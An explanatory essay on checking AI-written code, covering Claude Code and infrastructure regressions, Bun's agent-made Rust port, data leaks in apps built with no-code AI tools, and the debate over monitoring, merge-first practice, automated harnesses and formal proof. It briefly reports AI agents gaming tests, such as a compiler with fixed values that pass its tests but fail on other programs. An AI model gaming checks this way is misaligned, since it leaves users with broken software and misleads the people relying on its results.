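The three changes affected different users at different times. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains that the symptoms people described depended on when they used the product and which features they relied on. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first couldn't distinguish the reports from the usual feedback. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) criticises the company for taking seven weeks to explain the problem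 while users assumed they were doing something wrong.

Anthropic says it will have more of its staff use exactly the version that customers get, test every change to the standing instructions separately on each model, and use a more gradual release for changes that might reduce quality. It also credits users with making the repairs possible, particularly those who sent feedback from inside the program or posted examples that engineers could reproduce.

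### Faults in running the model

Customers had made similar complaints in August and September 2025, but the cause was different. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) attributes the problems to faults in the systems that run the models. These faults could affect requests to Claude from any app. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system picked lower-quality responses too often.

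*Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) reproduces Anthropic's dates for the faults. One fault affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, and its effects grew in the last week. Another affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and the smaller Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September. Anthropic had already reported a 56.5-hour problem with two larger models. Its incident log, *Model output quality* (Anthropic, 2025), shows that the company was still adding to the list of affected models on 12 September.

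Anthropic admitted that it had taken too long to notice the faults. They initially looked like normal variation, because a model can answer the same question well and badly on the same day. Engineers also had more places to look because the models ran on three kinds of hardware.

Users cannot easily tell a server fault from a product fault, because both make Claude's answers worse. Complaints about quality are therefore poor evidence about AI-written code, even when the product contains a lot of it.

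### Bun's move to a new language

Bun runs programs written in JavaScript, the main programming language of the web, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. Anthropic bought it in December 2025, and Claude Code runs on it. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, originally wrote it in Zig, a language that requires programmers to free memory by hand, and mistakes in that work had regularly caused crashes and memory leaks. Rust, another language, frees memory automatically in most cases, and its compiler rejects many of the remaining mistakes.

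*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI agents translated all 535,496 lines of Bun's Zig code to Rust in 11 days in May. Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude writing rules for converting each Zig pattern to Rust, and tried the process on three files. Up to 64 agents then worked at once on all 1,448 files. One agent wrote each piece, two others reviewed it, and another made the corrections. The reviewers saw the finished change but not the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the change was wrong. When agents kept making the same mistake, Sumner changed their instructions instead of fixing the code by hand.

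At first, none of the new code worked. The agents fixed about 16,000 compiler errors and then worked on the failing tests until they all passed on every platform Bun supports. The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year.

The tests were unusually good for this purpose. They are written in TypeScript, which Bun runs, so the same tests worked on the old and new versions. On Linux there were more than 60,000 tests, making about 1.4 million checks, and Sumner skipped or deleted none of them. The tests already existed when the translation began, so the agents' misunderstandings couldn't have shaped them. The old program also served as a detailed specification for the new one. A team that asks an agent for a new feature has neither such tests nor such a specification.

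Sumner merged the new code on 14 May but held back the official release. The team ran 11 rounds of AI security review and kept feeding generated inputs to the parts of Bun that read files, which led to about 15 fixes after 100 billion runs. Users could choose to install an early build. Claude Code's users got the new version from 17 June, two months before *Bun 1.4* (2026) announced the first stable release. Sumner says that Bun started faster on Linux but otherwise "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026) found the unreleased version by searching Claude Code's files, but an ordinary user would have had no reason to look.

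Prisma, which hosts other people's apps, tested the early build of Bun before relying on it. It had found that the stable version leaked memory and that database connections could get stuck after an app woke from a pause. In a test that read the same file repeatedly, the stable version used more than 900 megabytes after about 96 rounds, while the early build peaked at about 118 megabytes over 4,096 rounds. The stuck connections also recovered on the early build. Prisma launched a public beta on it because customers would certainly have run into the stable version's faults.

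By 8 July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, meaning things the translation had broken, and the team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. One involved assertions, which check a programmer's assumptions while a program runs. In Zig, the code inside Bun's assertions ran in every version, but the agents used a Rust equivalent that is left out of the released version. One of these assertions contained code needed by a feature that updates web pages as a developer edits them, so the feature worked in the team's test builds but broke for some users.

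In another case, an agent left a temporary number in the code, with a comment saying to replace it later. This cut the maximum number of long file names from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded. The team could easily have searched for assertions that change data and for unfinished placeholders, which might have revealed both faults before users ran into them.

More faults appeared after the stable release of 20 August. In *Bun v1.4.1* (2026), published two weeks later, Sumner lists fixes for 202 issues and describes 15 faults as regressions in version 1.4.0. One made network requests with a time limit of four seconds or less time out too early, and another broke a command for deleting folders, which affected a popular Prisma package. Sumner doesn't link these regressions to the translation, and version 1.4.0 also contained many new features that could have caused them.

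The repairs introduced two regressions, which the team fixed in *Bun v1.4.2* (2026) less than 23 hours later. One stopped programs from loading if they used Elysia, a popular toolkit for building web servers. That fault is easy to report, but the same mistake could also make a program calculate the wrong values without showing an error, and a user might never trace that to Bun.

The port looks like a success so far. Sumner counted 128 bugs in the last Zig version that no longer occur in the new one, compared with 19 regressions known in July. Sumner works for Anthropic, which sells the model, so Prisma's results are important independent support, though they cover only problems Prisma already had. Other companies may find the port hard to repeat. Gergely says in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that it took a motivated engineer who knew the code very well, an extremely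 thorough set of tests and a willingness to spend a lot on AI.

### Apps built by people who don't program

Tools such as Lovable, Replit and Base44 let people create a web app by describing it in ordinary language. The creator can easily see whether the buttons work, but it is much harder to see who else can read the data. For example, a tutor's app may show each student only their own marks while the database behind it returns every student's marks to anyone who queries it. The usual protection is row-level security, which is database rules that determine which records each person may read.

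In March 2025, Matt Palmer, an engineer at Replit, tested 1,645 apps made with Lovable and found that 170 of them, about one in ten, leaked user data because they lacked these checks, according to anintent. Replit competes with Lovable, but an engineer at another company reproduced the problem with 15 lines of code and within an hour collected debt balances and home addresses from several apps.

Symbiotic Security's *We Scanned 1,072 Vibe Coded Apps, 98% Had Security Flaws!* (2026) covers apps from five tools, all using the same database service. About half of the flaws were low-risk or informational, so the 16% of apps (173) with at least one critical flaw are a more useful measure than the 98%. Symbiotic sells security products. It also didn't scan similar apps built by professional programmers, so its results can't show how much of the problem is due to AI.

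The security firm Red Access ran the largest search. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that the firm found 380,000 publicly accessible apps and other files made with four tools, and that about 5,000 of them contained sensitive corporate data. Axios confirmed several cases, including an app with a shipping company's vessel schedules. Accounts of the 5,000 differ. PPC Land's *Vibe coded apps are exposing corporate and personal data* (2026) describes them as having essentially no security controls, while OECD's *AI-Coded Apps Leak Sensitive Data Due to Poor Security* (2026) describes them as exposing corporate and personal data. An app with no login isn't necessarily leaking anything, since many websites are meant to be public.

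Some of these apps may contain no faulty code. Researchers told Axios that some tools made apps public unless the creator changed a setting, and search engines then listed many of them. Making apps private by default would probably prevent this, but better models wouldn't.

In other cases the generated code was clearly wrong. Rankiteo's *Supabase and Lovable* describes an app for writing exams and managing grades that had more than 18,000 users. The entrepreneur Taimur Khan reported 16 flaws in it, including a backwards access check that blocked legitimate users and let strangers read data, change grades and delete accounts. A teacher who couldn't log in might have complained, but would have had no hint that outsiders could get in.

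### Counting published vulnerabilities

Researchers at Georgia Tech have tried to count the security flaws that AI has introduced into published software. Their tracker, Vibe Security Radar, starts from public advisories, most of which have a number in the CVE list, the standard catalogue of known vulnerabilities. It traces each fix back to the commit that introduced the flaw, much as the SZZ method does for ordinary bugs. It then checks that commit for signs of an AI tool and uses language models to assess whether the AI-written code caused the flaw.

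By 24 March 2026, Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* had found 78 such vulnerabilities among 46,831 advisories, 43 of them of high or critical severity. That is 0.17%, but the percentage is unreliable because only 24% of the advisories came with a repair that the researchers could trace, and many developers leave no sign that they used AI. Hanqing Zhao, one of the researchers, calls the count a lower bound in The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*. Zhao gives the example of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent with more than 300 advisories. AI appears to have written much of it, but the team could confirm only about 20 cases.

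If AI caused all of OpenClaw's flaws, the tracker detected about one in 15 of them. At the same detection rate elsewhere, the 78 detected cases would represent more than 1,100 actual cases. This is only a rough estimate of how far off the count could be, because OpenClaw may be unusual and people probably introduced some of its flaws.

The number of vulnerabilities found in AI-generated code rose from 6 in January to 15 in February and at least 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. Developers were using AI for more of their code, and researchers with AI tools were finding more flaws of every kind, so the increase doesn't show that AI-written code became less secure.

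The count also misses most of the harm in home-made apps. The catalogue mainly covers software that many people install, so a leak in one tutor's website would rarely get an entry. The missing checks in apps built with Lovable have a single CVE number, even though Palmer found them in 170 apps.

### When users' reports work

Users can report only the faults they notice, and their reports then have to stand out from the complaints that arrive every day. Suppose a coding tool has a million daily users, and one in 1,000 complains about quality on a normal day. The company gets about 1,000 complaints, give or take 30 by chance alone. If a new fault affects 5,000 people and one in 100 of them complains, the extra 50 complaints could easily be mistaken for normal variation. They would stand out if they all quoted the same new error message.

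Claude Code's problems were mostly of the vague kind, and Bun's were often specific.

| Fault | Could users see it? | Could they report it? | Time until the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort in Claude Code | Yes | Yes | 34 days |
| Lost reasoning in Claude Code | Only the symptoms | Yes, but vaguely | 15 days |
| Faults in running Claude, 2025 | Only the symptoms | Yes, but vaguely | 10 days and 30 days |
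| Bun programs failing to load with Elysia | Yes | Yes, with a short example | Under a day |
| Exposed data in AI-built apps | Usually not | Only if someone told them | Often unknown |

The users of Claude Code and Bun are mostly programmers. Like the early Linux users Raymond praised, many can reduce a bug to a few lines of code that an engineer can run. Both products have a team that reads bug reports and can release a new version the same day. An app that an office worker made in an afternoon may have nobody maintaining it, and its creator may not understand a report about database rules.

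The people whose data leaks may never have used the app. PPC Land mentions customer contact details among the exposed data, and the companies that data belongs to may not know about the exposure. A customer whose phone number is stored in a supplier's home-made app can't report a fault in it if they don't know the app exists.

These people are harmed by missing checks without being the testers. Before it lets a creator publish an app, the company behind the tool can easily run a basic check by trying to read the app's private data without logging in. If nobody does this, the leak stays open until an outsider looks, and sometimes for longer. The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days* describes one exposure that lasted nearly seven weeks. Researchers usually report the leaks they find, but thieves have good reason to keep quiet, so nobody knows how often thieves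 found a leak first.

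## The dispute over monitoring as a substitute for checking

A company that wants its customers to find fewer faults can check more before release or get better at noticing faults afterwards. Engineers disagree about which is more worthwhile now that agents write so much code. Their positions are less opposed than their slogans, since advocates of testing in production also want tests before release, and advocates of mathematical proof still value ordinary testing. They disagree about what each kind of check can find and who should be exposed to a fault until it is found.

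### Live use as the real test

Honeycomb's *Production Is Where the Rigor Goes*, by co-founder Charity Majors, responds to a February 2026 meeting of well-known engineers in Utah. They had discussed where careful checking should happen once AI writes the code, and their summary listed five places, including specifications and tests. Majors welcomes all five but complains that the list leaves out production. Honeycomb sells tools for observability, the ability to answer new questions about a live system from the data it records.

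Majors argues that code alone doesn't determine what a system does, because it behaves differently under different conditions. More testing before release brings diminishing returns, so past some point a team learns more by releasing the change and watching it. Majors compares tests and formal methods to flight simulators, and production to flying the plane. Live use can also show whether people want a change, which no test can.

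In *AI demands more engineering discipline. Not less* (2026), Majors denies telling anyone to drop code review, though she thinks people are poor at it because they miss small details and get used to repetition. In *AI enthusiasts are in a race against time* (2026), she suggests asking sceptical engineers what would make them comfortable releasing code they hadn't read. Possible answers include better tests, feature flags, fewer dependencies between parts of the system, and a first trial on something small.

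Majors's model of success is Fin, a software company formerly called Intercom, which tripled its merged pull requests per person in nine months while downtime fell by 35%. She credits Fin's existing discipline, but code quality there still declined for 18 months before it began to recover. She also guesses that fewer than one team in ten works in the short feedback loops she recommends, so most companies would struggle to copy Fin.

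Others put the case more strongly. Williams, in *ICYMI*, a post that also promotes Honeycomb's product, calls verification in production "the only way to confirm" that code achieves its purpose. LeadDev's *We're on call for code nobody wrote* (2026) advises companies to stop requiring that a human understand code before its release, and to invest in detecting faults and containing the damage.

The main weakness of this approach is that monitoring catches a fault only if it leaves a trace that someone recognises as wrong. Barton's *How we built a real-world evaluation platform for autonomous SRE agents* describes a new feature that made an AI agent at Datadog, another monitoring company, worse at some of its investigations. Nothing crashed, no test failed, and the company had no reliable way to detect the decline. The comparison with flying also supports checking before release, because pilots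 practise engine failures in simulators rather than with passengers on board.

Majors would reply that most monitoring is too coarse, and that dashboards of averages can't replace detailed records. If the online shop stores each order's discount codes, app version and final price together, an engineer can check whether customers who entered two codes were charged a negative amount, but only if someone thinks to ask that question.

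### Merging first and correcting later

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a product built at OpenAI for which the company's Codex agent wrote all the code, including the tests. Three engineers, later seven, directed the agent from late August 2025. Five months later the project had about a million lines of code and 1,500 merged pull requests. Hundreds of OpenAI staff and some outside testers with early access used the product.

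The team could not have read all this code. The project grew by about 670 lines per pull request. At 300 lines an hour, the three original engineers would each have needed more than six months of full-time work to read a million lines, even if they had split the reading between them. People could review a change but didn't have to. Codex reviewed its own work and requested reviews from other agents, then revised the change until they approved it.

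Few checks could block a merge. If a test failed only some of the time, the team often reran it later instead of holding up the change. Lopopolo explains that when agents produce far more than people can attend to, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive," but adds that the same policy would be irresponsible for a team with low output.

Waiting to merge becomes a bigger problem as output grows, because unmerged changes can conflict with each other. If three engineers each produced 3.5 pull requests a day and every request waited a day, about 10 would be open at a time, making 45 pairs that might conflict. Tessl's *OpenAI's Framework for Shipping Code at 70 PRs/Week* (2026) reports that output later reached 70 per engineer per week. For seven engineers, that is about 100 each working day, and a one-day wait would create nearly 5,000 pairs. (Tessl gives the starting rate as 3.5 a week,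 but OpenAI's own post says 3.5 a day, so output grew about fourfold, not twentyfold.) However, Lopopolo says in Latent Space's *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires* that models now resolve such conflicts very well, which makes waiting less of a problem too.

Merging a change to the product, a desktop app, doesn't release it. Lopopolo told Latent Space that a person starts each release, and a person then approves a short trial of the finished app before users get it. Most human review happens after merging, so the podcast's headline claim of "0% human review" applies only to the period before a merge.

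The agents also did a lot of testing. Codex could launch a separate copy of the app for each change, click through it, take screenshots and read its logs. Given a bug report, it could record a video of the fault, repair the code and record another of the repaired app. The team tried to turn each mistake into a permanent rule. For example, if a missing time limit set off an alarm, an engineer could ask Codex to add the limit and to require one on every network call.

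In *Harness Engineering*, a response from the consultancy Thoughtworks, Böckeler (2026) objects that these measures mainly keep the code easy to maintain and lack adequate "verification of functionality and behaviour". Böckeler also points out that OpenAI has an interest in people believing that AI can maintain code. The criticism overlooks the agents' trials of the running app, but it is partly justified. In a later talk, also called *Harness Engineering* (2026), Lopopolo said that testing of the finished app was weak at first because agents lacked the tools and instructions to download, launch and inspect it. The team had also told its AI reviewers to lean towards merging, because the agent writing the code had been acting on every comment and some changes never got finished.

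Corrections take the team little effort, but bugs also waste users' time. If a bug wastes ten minutes for everyone who encounters it, 300 colleagues would lose 50 hours and three million customers would lose 500,000, though the team would do the same work to fix it. Colleagues and early testers also know that the product is unfinished and can usually reach the people who make it, which is rarely true of the public.

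Lopopolo doesn't claim that the method suits everyone. The project started from scratch and didn't need the very high reliability of infrastructure. The same reasoning can apply to software released to the public when faults briefly waste users' time and do no lasting harm. For more serious faults, a company can still merge code quickly if it checks thoroughly between merging and release.

### Automated checks first, live data second

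*Closing the verification loop*, by Keles, Menon and colleagues, describes what Datadog calls "harness-first" engineering. A harness here is a set of automated checks that an agent's code has to pass. People write down the rules the system must obey, strengthen the checks and approve major design decisions, and the agent revises its code until it passes. A new automated rule can catch the same kind of mistake in every later version, while a reviewer's comment improves one change.

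The engineers tried this on two systems. One, redis-rust, is a replacement for Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory for speed. The other, Helix, passes streams of messages between programs. For redis-rust, they added checks one layer at a time, as they found mistakes the existing layers had missed.

| Check | How it works | What it caught |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a simple copy | A basic lookup table gets the same commands, and the answers should match | Basic errors in redis-rust's answers |
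| Simulation | The real code runs in a simulated environment where disks and connections fail | A bug in Helix that lost data |
| Consistency test | Results must look as if commands ran one at a time | A speed improvement that broke redis-rust |
| Telemetry | The new system handles the same workload as the old one | Memory use eight times that of Redis |

Because of a bug, Helix discarded data from memory before the disk had safely stored it. If the disk failed at that moment, the program never retried, and the data was lost. A reviewer could easily have missed this, and a normal test would rarely have triggered it. Because the simulation can replay exactly the same sequence of events, the agent was able to trace the loss to the line responsible.

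Each simulation takes about five seconds. The engineers first ran 500 for each component and later 10 million across all of them. If no failure occurs in 500 runs, the failure rate in such runs is probably below one in 167. If none occurs in 10 million runs, it is probably below one in 3.3 million. These limits apply only to the kinds of problems the simulator creates.

Telemetry exposed a memory problem that no check on redis-rust's answers would have flagged. The agent had reserved a large block of memory at startup to do well on a speed test, but the program still gave correct answers. With the measurements, the agent cut memory use by 87%, to roughly the level of Redis. Both systems were running in staging, Datadog's trial environment, so this telemetry was itself a check before release.

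For one narrow task, Datadog has removed people from the process. In *Closing the verification loop, Part 2*, Chen and Nalla describe a function that adds up customers' measurements as they arrive. A model writes faster versions tailored to a particular customer's workload. The server tries each version on live messages that the model hasn't seen and rejects any whose output differs from the existing function's. In one run, the new version handled 26,263 messages a second, up from 7,106.

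Formal proofs in this system cover only the supporting libraries, so most of the evidence that a new version gives the right answers comes from comparing it with the old function. Chen and Nalla say full autonomy is possible because a machine can check every property that matters here. The old function defines the correct answer, so a new version has to reproduce any bug in the old one.

Keles and colleagues acknowledge that the harness may be wrong and that incomplete rules can create false confidence. They answer that telemetry will reveal the mismatch and the team can then correct the rules. This works for something like memory use, which engineers routinely measure, but less well for a requirement that nobody thought of, because nobody will be measuring it.

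The method also requires writing explicit rules, which took two to three times the mental effort of writing the code. Keles and colleagues recommend matching the effort to how serious a failure would be. Datadog has a commercial interest in the process because it sells monitoring and, according to TechTarget's *DASH 2026*, now also sells a tool that turns monitoring data into pull requests.

### Proof before release

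*When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) argues that testing provides confidence in software but not the guarantee that a proof provides. De Moura created Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. The difference matters more with AI because a model may write code that passes the tests without doing what it is supposed to do. De Moura's example is a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) that AI agents built in two weeks. Its 100,000 lines included fixed values that helped it pass its tests but would not work on other programs.

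Proving software correct used to be far too expensive for most programs. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system. Its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof to verify. At the same rate, the million lines in OpenAI's project would need about 2,300 person-years. Bugs in most programs cost the developer less than a proof would, partly because users bear much of the cost. Kleppmann expects language models to change this. A model can make many mistakes while writing a proof, because a small checking program rejects every invalid attempt and the model tries again.

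De Moura reports an early success with zlib, a widely used library for compressing data. With little human guidance, Claude rewrote it in Lean and proved that, for any data smaller than one gigabyte and every compression level,

decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

No set of tests could cover so many inputs. But the theorem doesn't guarantee everything a user would want, since a program that left the data unchanged in both directions would satisfy it without compressing anything. Part of the evidence that the Lean version does what zlib does is that it also passed the original library's tests.

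*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes an attempt to break this code with about 106 million machine-generated inputs. They exposed no memory faults in the proved code, but they did expose two bugs elsewhere. One was in the archive-reading code, which had no proofs. The content size recorded in a 156-byte file could be several exabytes, and the program crashed when it tried to reserve that much memory.

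The other bug was in the supporting code that every Lean program relies on. This code adds 24 bytes to the amount of memory a program requests. If the request is the largest number the computer can store, 2^64 − 1, the sum wraps round to 23. The program then reserves 23 bytes and may try to write far more data into them.

Compilers show the same pattern. Keles, in an essay on AI and formal verification, recalls that random testing found 79 bugs in GCC and 202 in Clang, but only two in CompCert, which engineers had largely proved correct. Both were in a part without proofs. This is strong evidence that proof removes the faults it covers. The foundations of a proof still need other checks, and Lean (2026) encourages people to build independent proof checkers because disagreements between them expose bugs.

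A harder problem is that the specification can be wrong or missing. Keles points out that most programs have no formal specification and that the code is often the only complete description of what they should do. A model can translate a request into formal rules, but no machine can prove that the rules match what the person meant. Kleppmann accepts that the hard part shifts from writing the proof to defining the right properties. De Moura asks who decides what "correct" means for a medical device or a voting system.

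De Moura suggests using a slow program that is obviously correct as the specification for a fast one. Someone who reads 300 lines an hour can check a 100-line specification in 20 minutes, even if the program it describes has 10,000 lines, but a specification as long as the code saves no reading. It is hard to prove how fast a program will run on a particular machine, so Keles favours proving a simple version correct and then testing the fast version against it with random inputs.

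### A person who answers for the change

In *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works*, Osmani (2026) asks for practical evidence rather than formal proof. For each pull request, the developer should state its purpose in a sentence or two, use test results, screenshots or logs to show that the change works, explain its risk and AI's role in writing it, and direct the reviewer to one or two places that need judgement. Osmani thinks someone who can't supply these things doesn't understand the change well enough to ask for approval.

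This puts more of the work on the person submitting the code, who can no longer rely on a reviewer to find out whether it runs. It also means somebody can explain the code when it fails. For code that handles payments, logins, secrets or data from strangers, Osmani also requires a security scan and a person to consider how an attacker might abuse it.

But Osmani concedes that human review limits a team's speed once agents write code faster than people can review it. The maintainers of the OCaml programming language rejected an AI-written pull request of 13,000 lines partly because nobody had time to review it. The sign-off rule that Amazon reportedly considered would have faced the same limit. LeadDev's *Shipping faster, thinking less?* (2026) adds that constantly prompting models and reviewing the results is burning developers out.

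Osmani recommends splitting work into small changes and letting AI reviewers handle routine problems, so that people can concentrate on purpose and risk. People then have less to read but still have many decisions to make. Reviewing 100 pull requests a day takes more than eight hours, even at five minutes each. Some companies hand most of this work to agents. AAIF describes how A Place for Mom, a company that helps families find care for older relatives, used a ten-stage review by agents and merged 2,822 pull requests in ten months. A named person responsible for a change has a reason to look for faults but may still miss them.

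### What divides them

These engineers often have different failures in mind. Lopopolo writes about an unfinished app that colleagues use, while de Moura writes about cryptography, databases and medical devices. A team can quickly repair a confusing screen, but it can't make a leaked key secret again. A company therefore has to know how reversible a failure would be before deciding whose advice to take.

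They also differ in how soon they expect faults to show. This matters because faster repair spares only a small share of the people affected when a fault goes unnoticed for long. Suppose a fault affects 1,000 people a day, and AI cuts the repair time from a day to ten minutes. If monitoring detects the fault within ten minutes, the faster repair reduces the number affected from about 1,000 to 14. If nobody notices for 90 days, the number falls only from 91,000 to about 90,000.

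Consent gets less attention than it deserves. Majors argues that whoever has to deal with the consequences should generally have the final say over what is released. She is writing about on-call engineers, but the same reasoning applies to customers, who rarely have any say. Liability rules may compensate some of them afterwards, but don't let them choose whether to take the risk.

The hardest disagreement is over whether checking software will become easier as quickly as writing it has. Keles and colleagues think agents have reversed the old trade-off, because agents can write simulations and formal specifications that once took months, while human review has become the bottleneck. De Moura and Kleppmann are also hopeful about proof. Majors is more doubtful, and says that anyone who has moved an old database to a new system should be humble about their ability to write down everything its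 users expect.

The successes so far support both views. Claude could work from a published description of the zlib format, and Datadog's agents could imitate Redis and the messaging system Kafka. In each case, someone had already decided what the program should do. Running checks has become much easier, but there is less evidence that AI has made it easy to decide what to check in a new product.

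### A moved button and a payroll calculation

Suppose an agent makes two changes. One moves the "Pay" button on an online shop's checkout page from the bottom to the top. The other rewrites a program that pays 20,000 hourly workers every two weeks. The workers should earn one and a half times their normal wage for hours beyond 40 in any week, but the agent's code pays overtime only for hours beyond 80 over the two weeks. Someone who earns $20 an hour and works 50 hours one week and 30 the next should get $1,700, but gets $1,600.

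The table applies each approach to both changes.

| Approach | Moved button | Payroll calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Majors | Show it to some customers and compare completed purchases | Test it first, then examine detailed pay records |
| Lopopolo | Let an agent try the page, then merge and adjust later | Merge it, but have a person approve a trial run before payday |
| Datadog | Check that the button appears on every screen size, then watch sales | Compare it with the old program on many timesheets |
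| De Moura and Kleppmann | Prove little or nothing | Prove that it matches a short pay formula |
| Osmani | Attach a screenshot and state the purpose | Attach payslips worked out by hand, and make a person responsible |

Only customers can show whether the new button position is better. If 60% of them normally complete their purchase, the shop needs about 9,500 people on each version to have a good chance of detecting a fall to 58%. A worse layout slows customers down a little and loses the shop some sales, but a feature flag restores the old page in seconds, so a long review would probably cost more than it saved. But Majors notes that people don't want to find the buttons moved every morning, so a shop shouldn't run such trials constantly.

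An automated browser test with very large text is still worth running. Suppose the new position puts the button off the screen for the 1% of customers who use text that large. They could buy nothing, but the share of completed purchases would fall by only 0.6 percentage points, which the comparison would probably miss. The test would find the fault in seconds.

Monitoring is a poor way to find the payroll fault. If 1,000 workers are each underpaid by $100, the total shortfall is $100,000 on a payroll of about $32 million. Ordinary changes in working hours would easily hide a difference of 0.3%. Every payment still goes through, and a worker checking a payslip is likely to be the first to notice. The company can pay the missing money later, but by then the worker may have been late with the rent.

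Majors accepts that people don't want financial transactions that complete only "most of the time". In the payroll example, all the transactions complete, but some of the amounts are wrong. Lopopolo's trial run would reveal the fault only if somebody included a worker whose hours vary from week to week. Datadog's method is much more reliable, because the company can run last year's timesheets through both the old program and the rewrite. It would compare 520,000 payslips, and about 26,000 would differ. If the rewrite was meant to leave pay unchanged, a single difference is enough to stop the release.

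If the company is also changing its overtime rule, the old program is no longer a guide and the team needs a specification. For an hourly wage *r* and weekly hours *h*1 and *h*2, the correct pay is

r(h1 + h2) + 0.5r[max(h1 − 40, 0) + max(h2 − 40, 0)]

A model could prove that the new program matches this formula for every possible timesheet. But an agent that had misread the rule would probably write max(h1 + h2 − 80, 0) in the formula as well, so the proof would succeed and the program would still underpay the same people.

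Osmani's kind of evidence could catch this mistake. Someone who knows the pay rules can take a few minutes to work out the correct payslip for a 50-hour week followed by a 30-hour week, however long the program is. Live data can help that person choose examples, because real timesheets contain working patterns that nobody would think to invent. The team can test all of these examples before payday without paying anyone the wrong amount.
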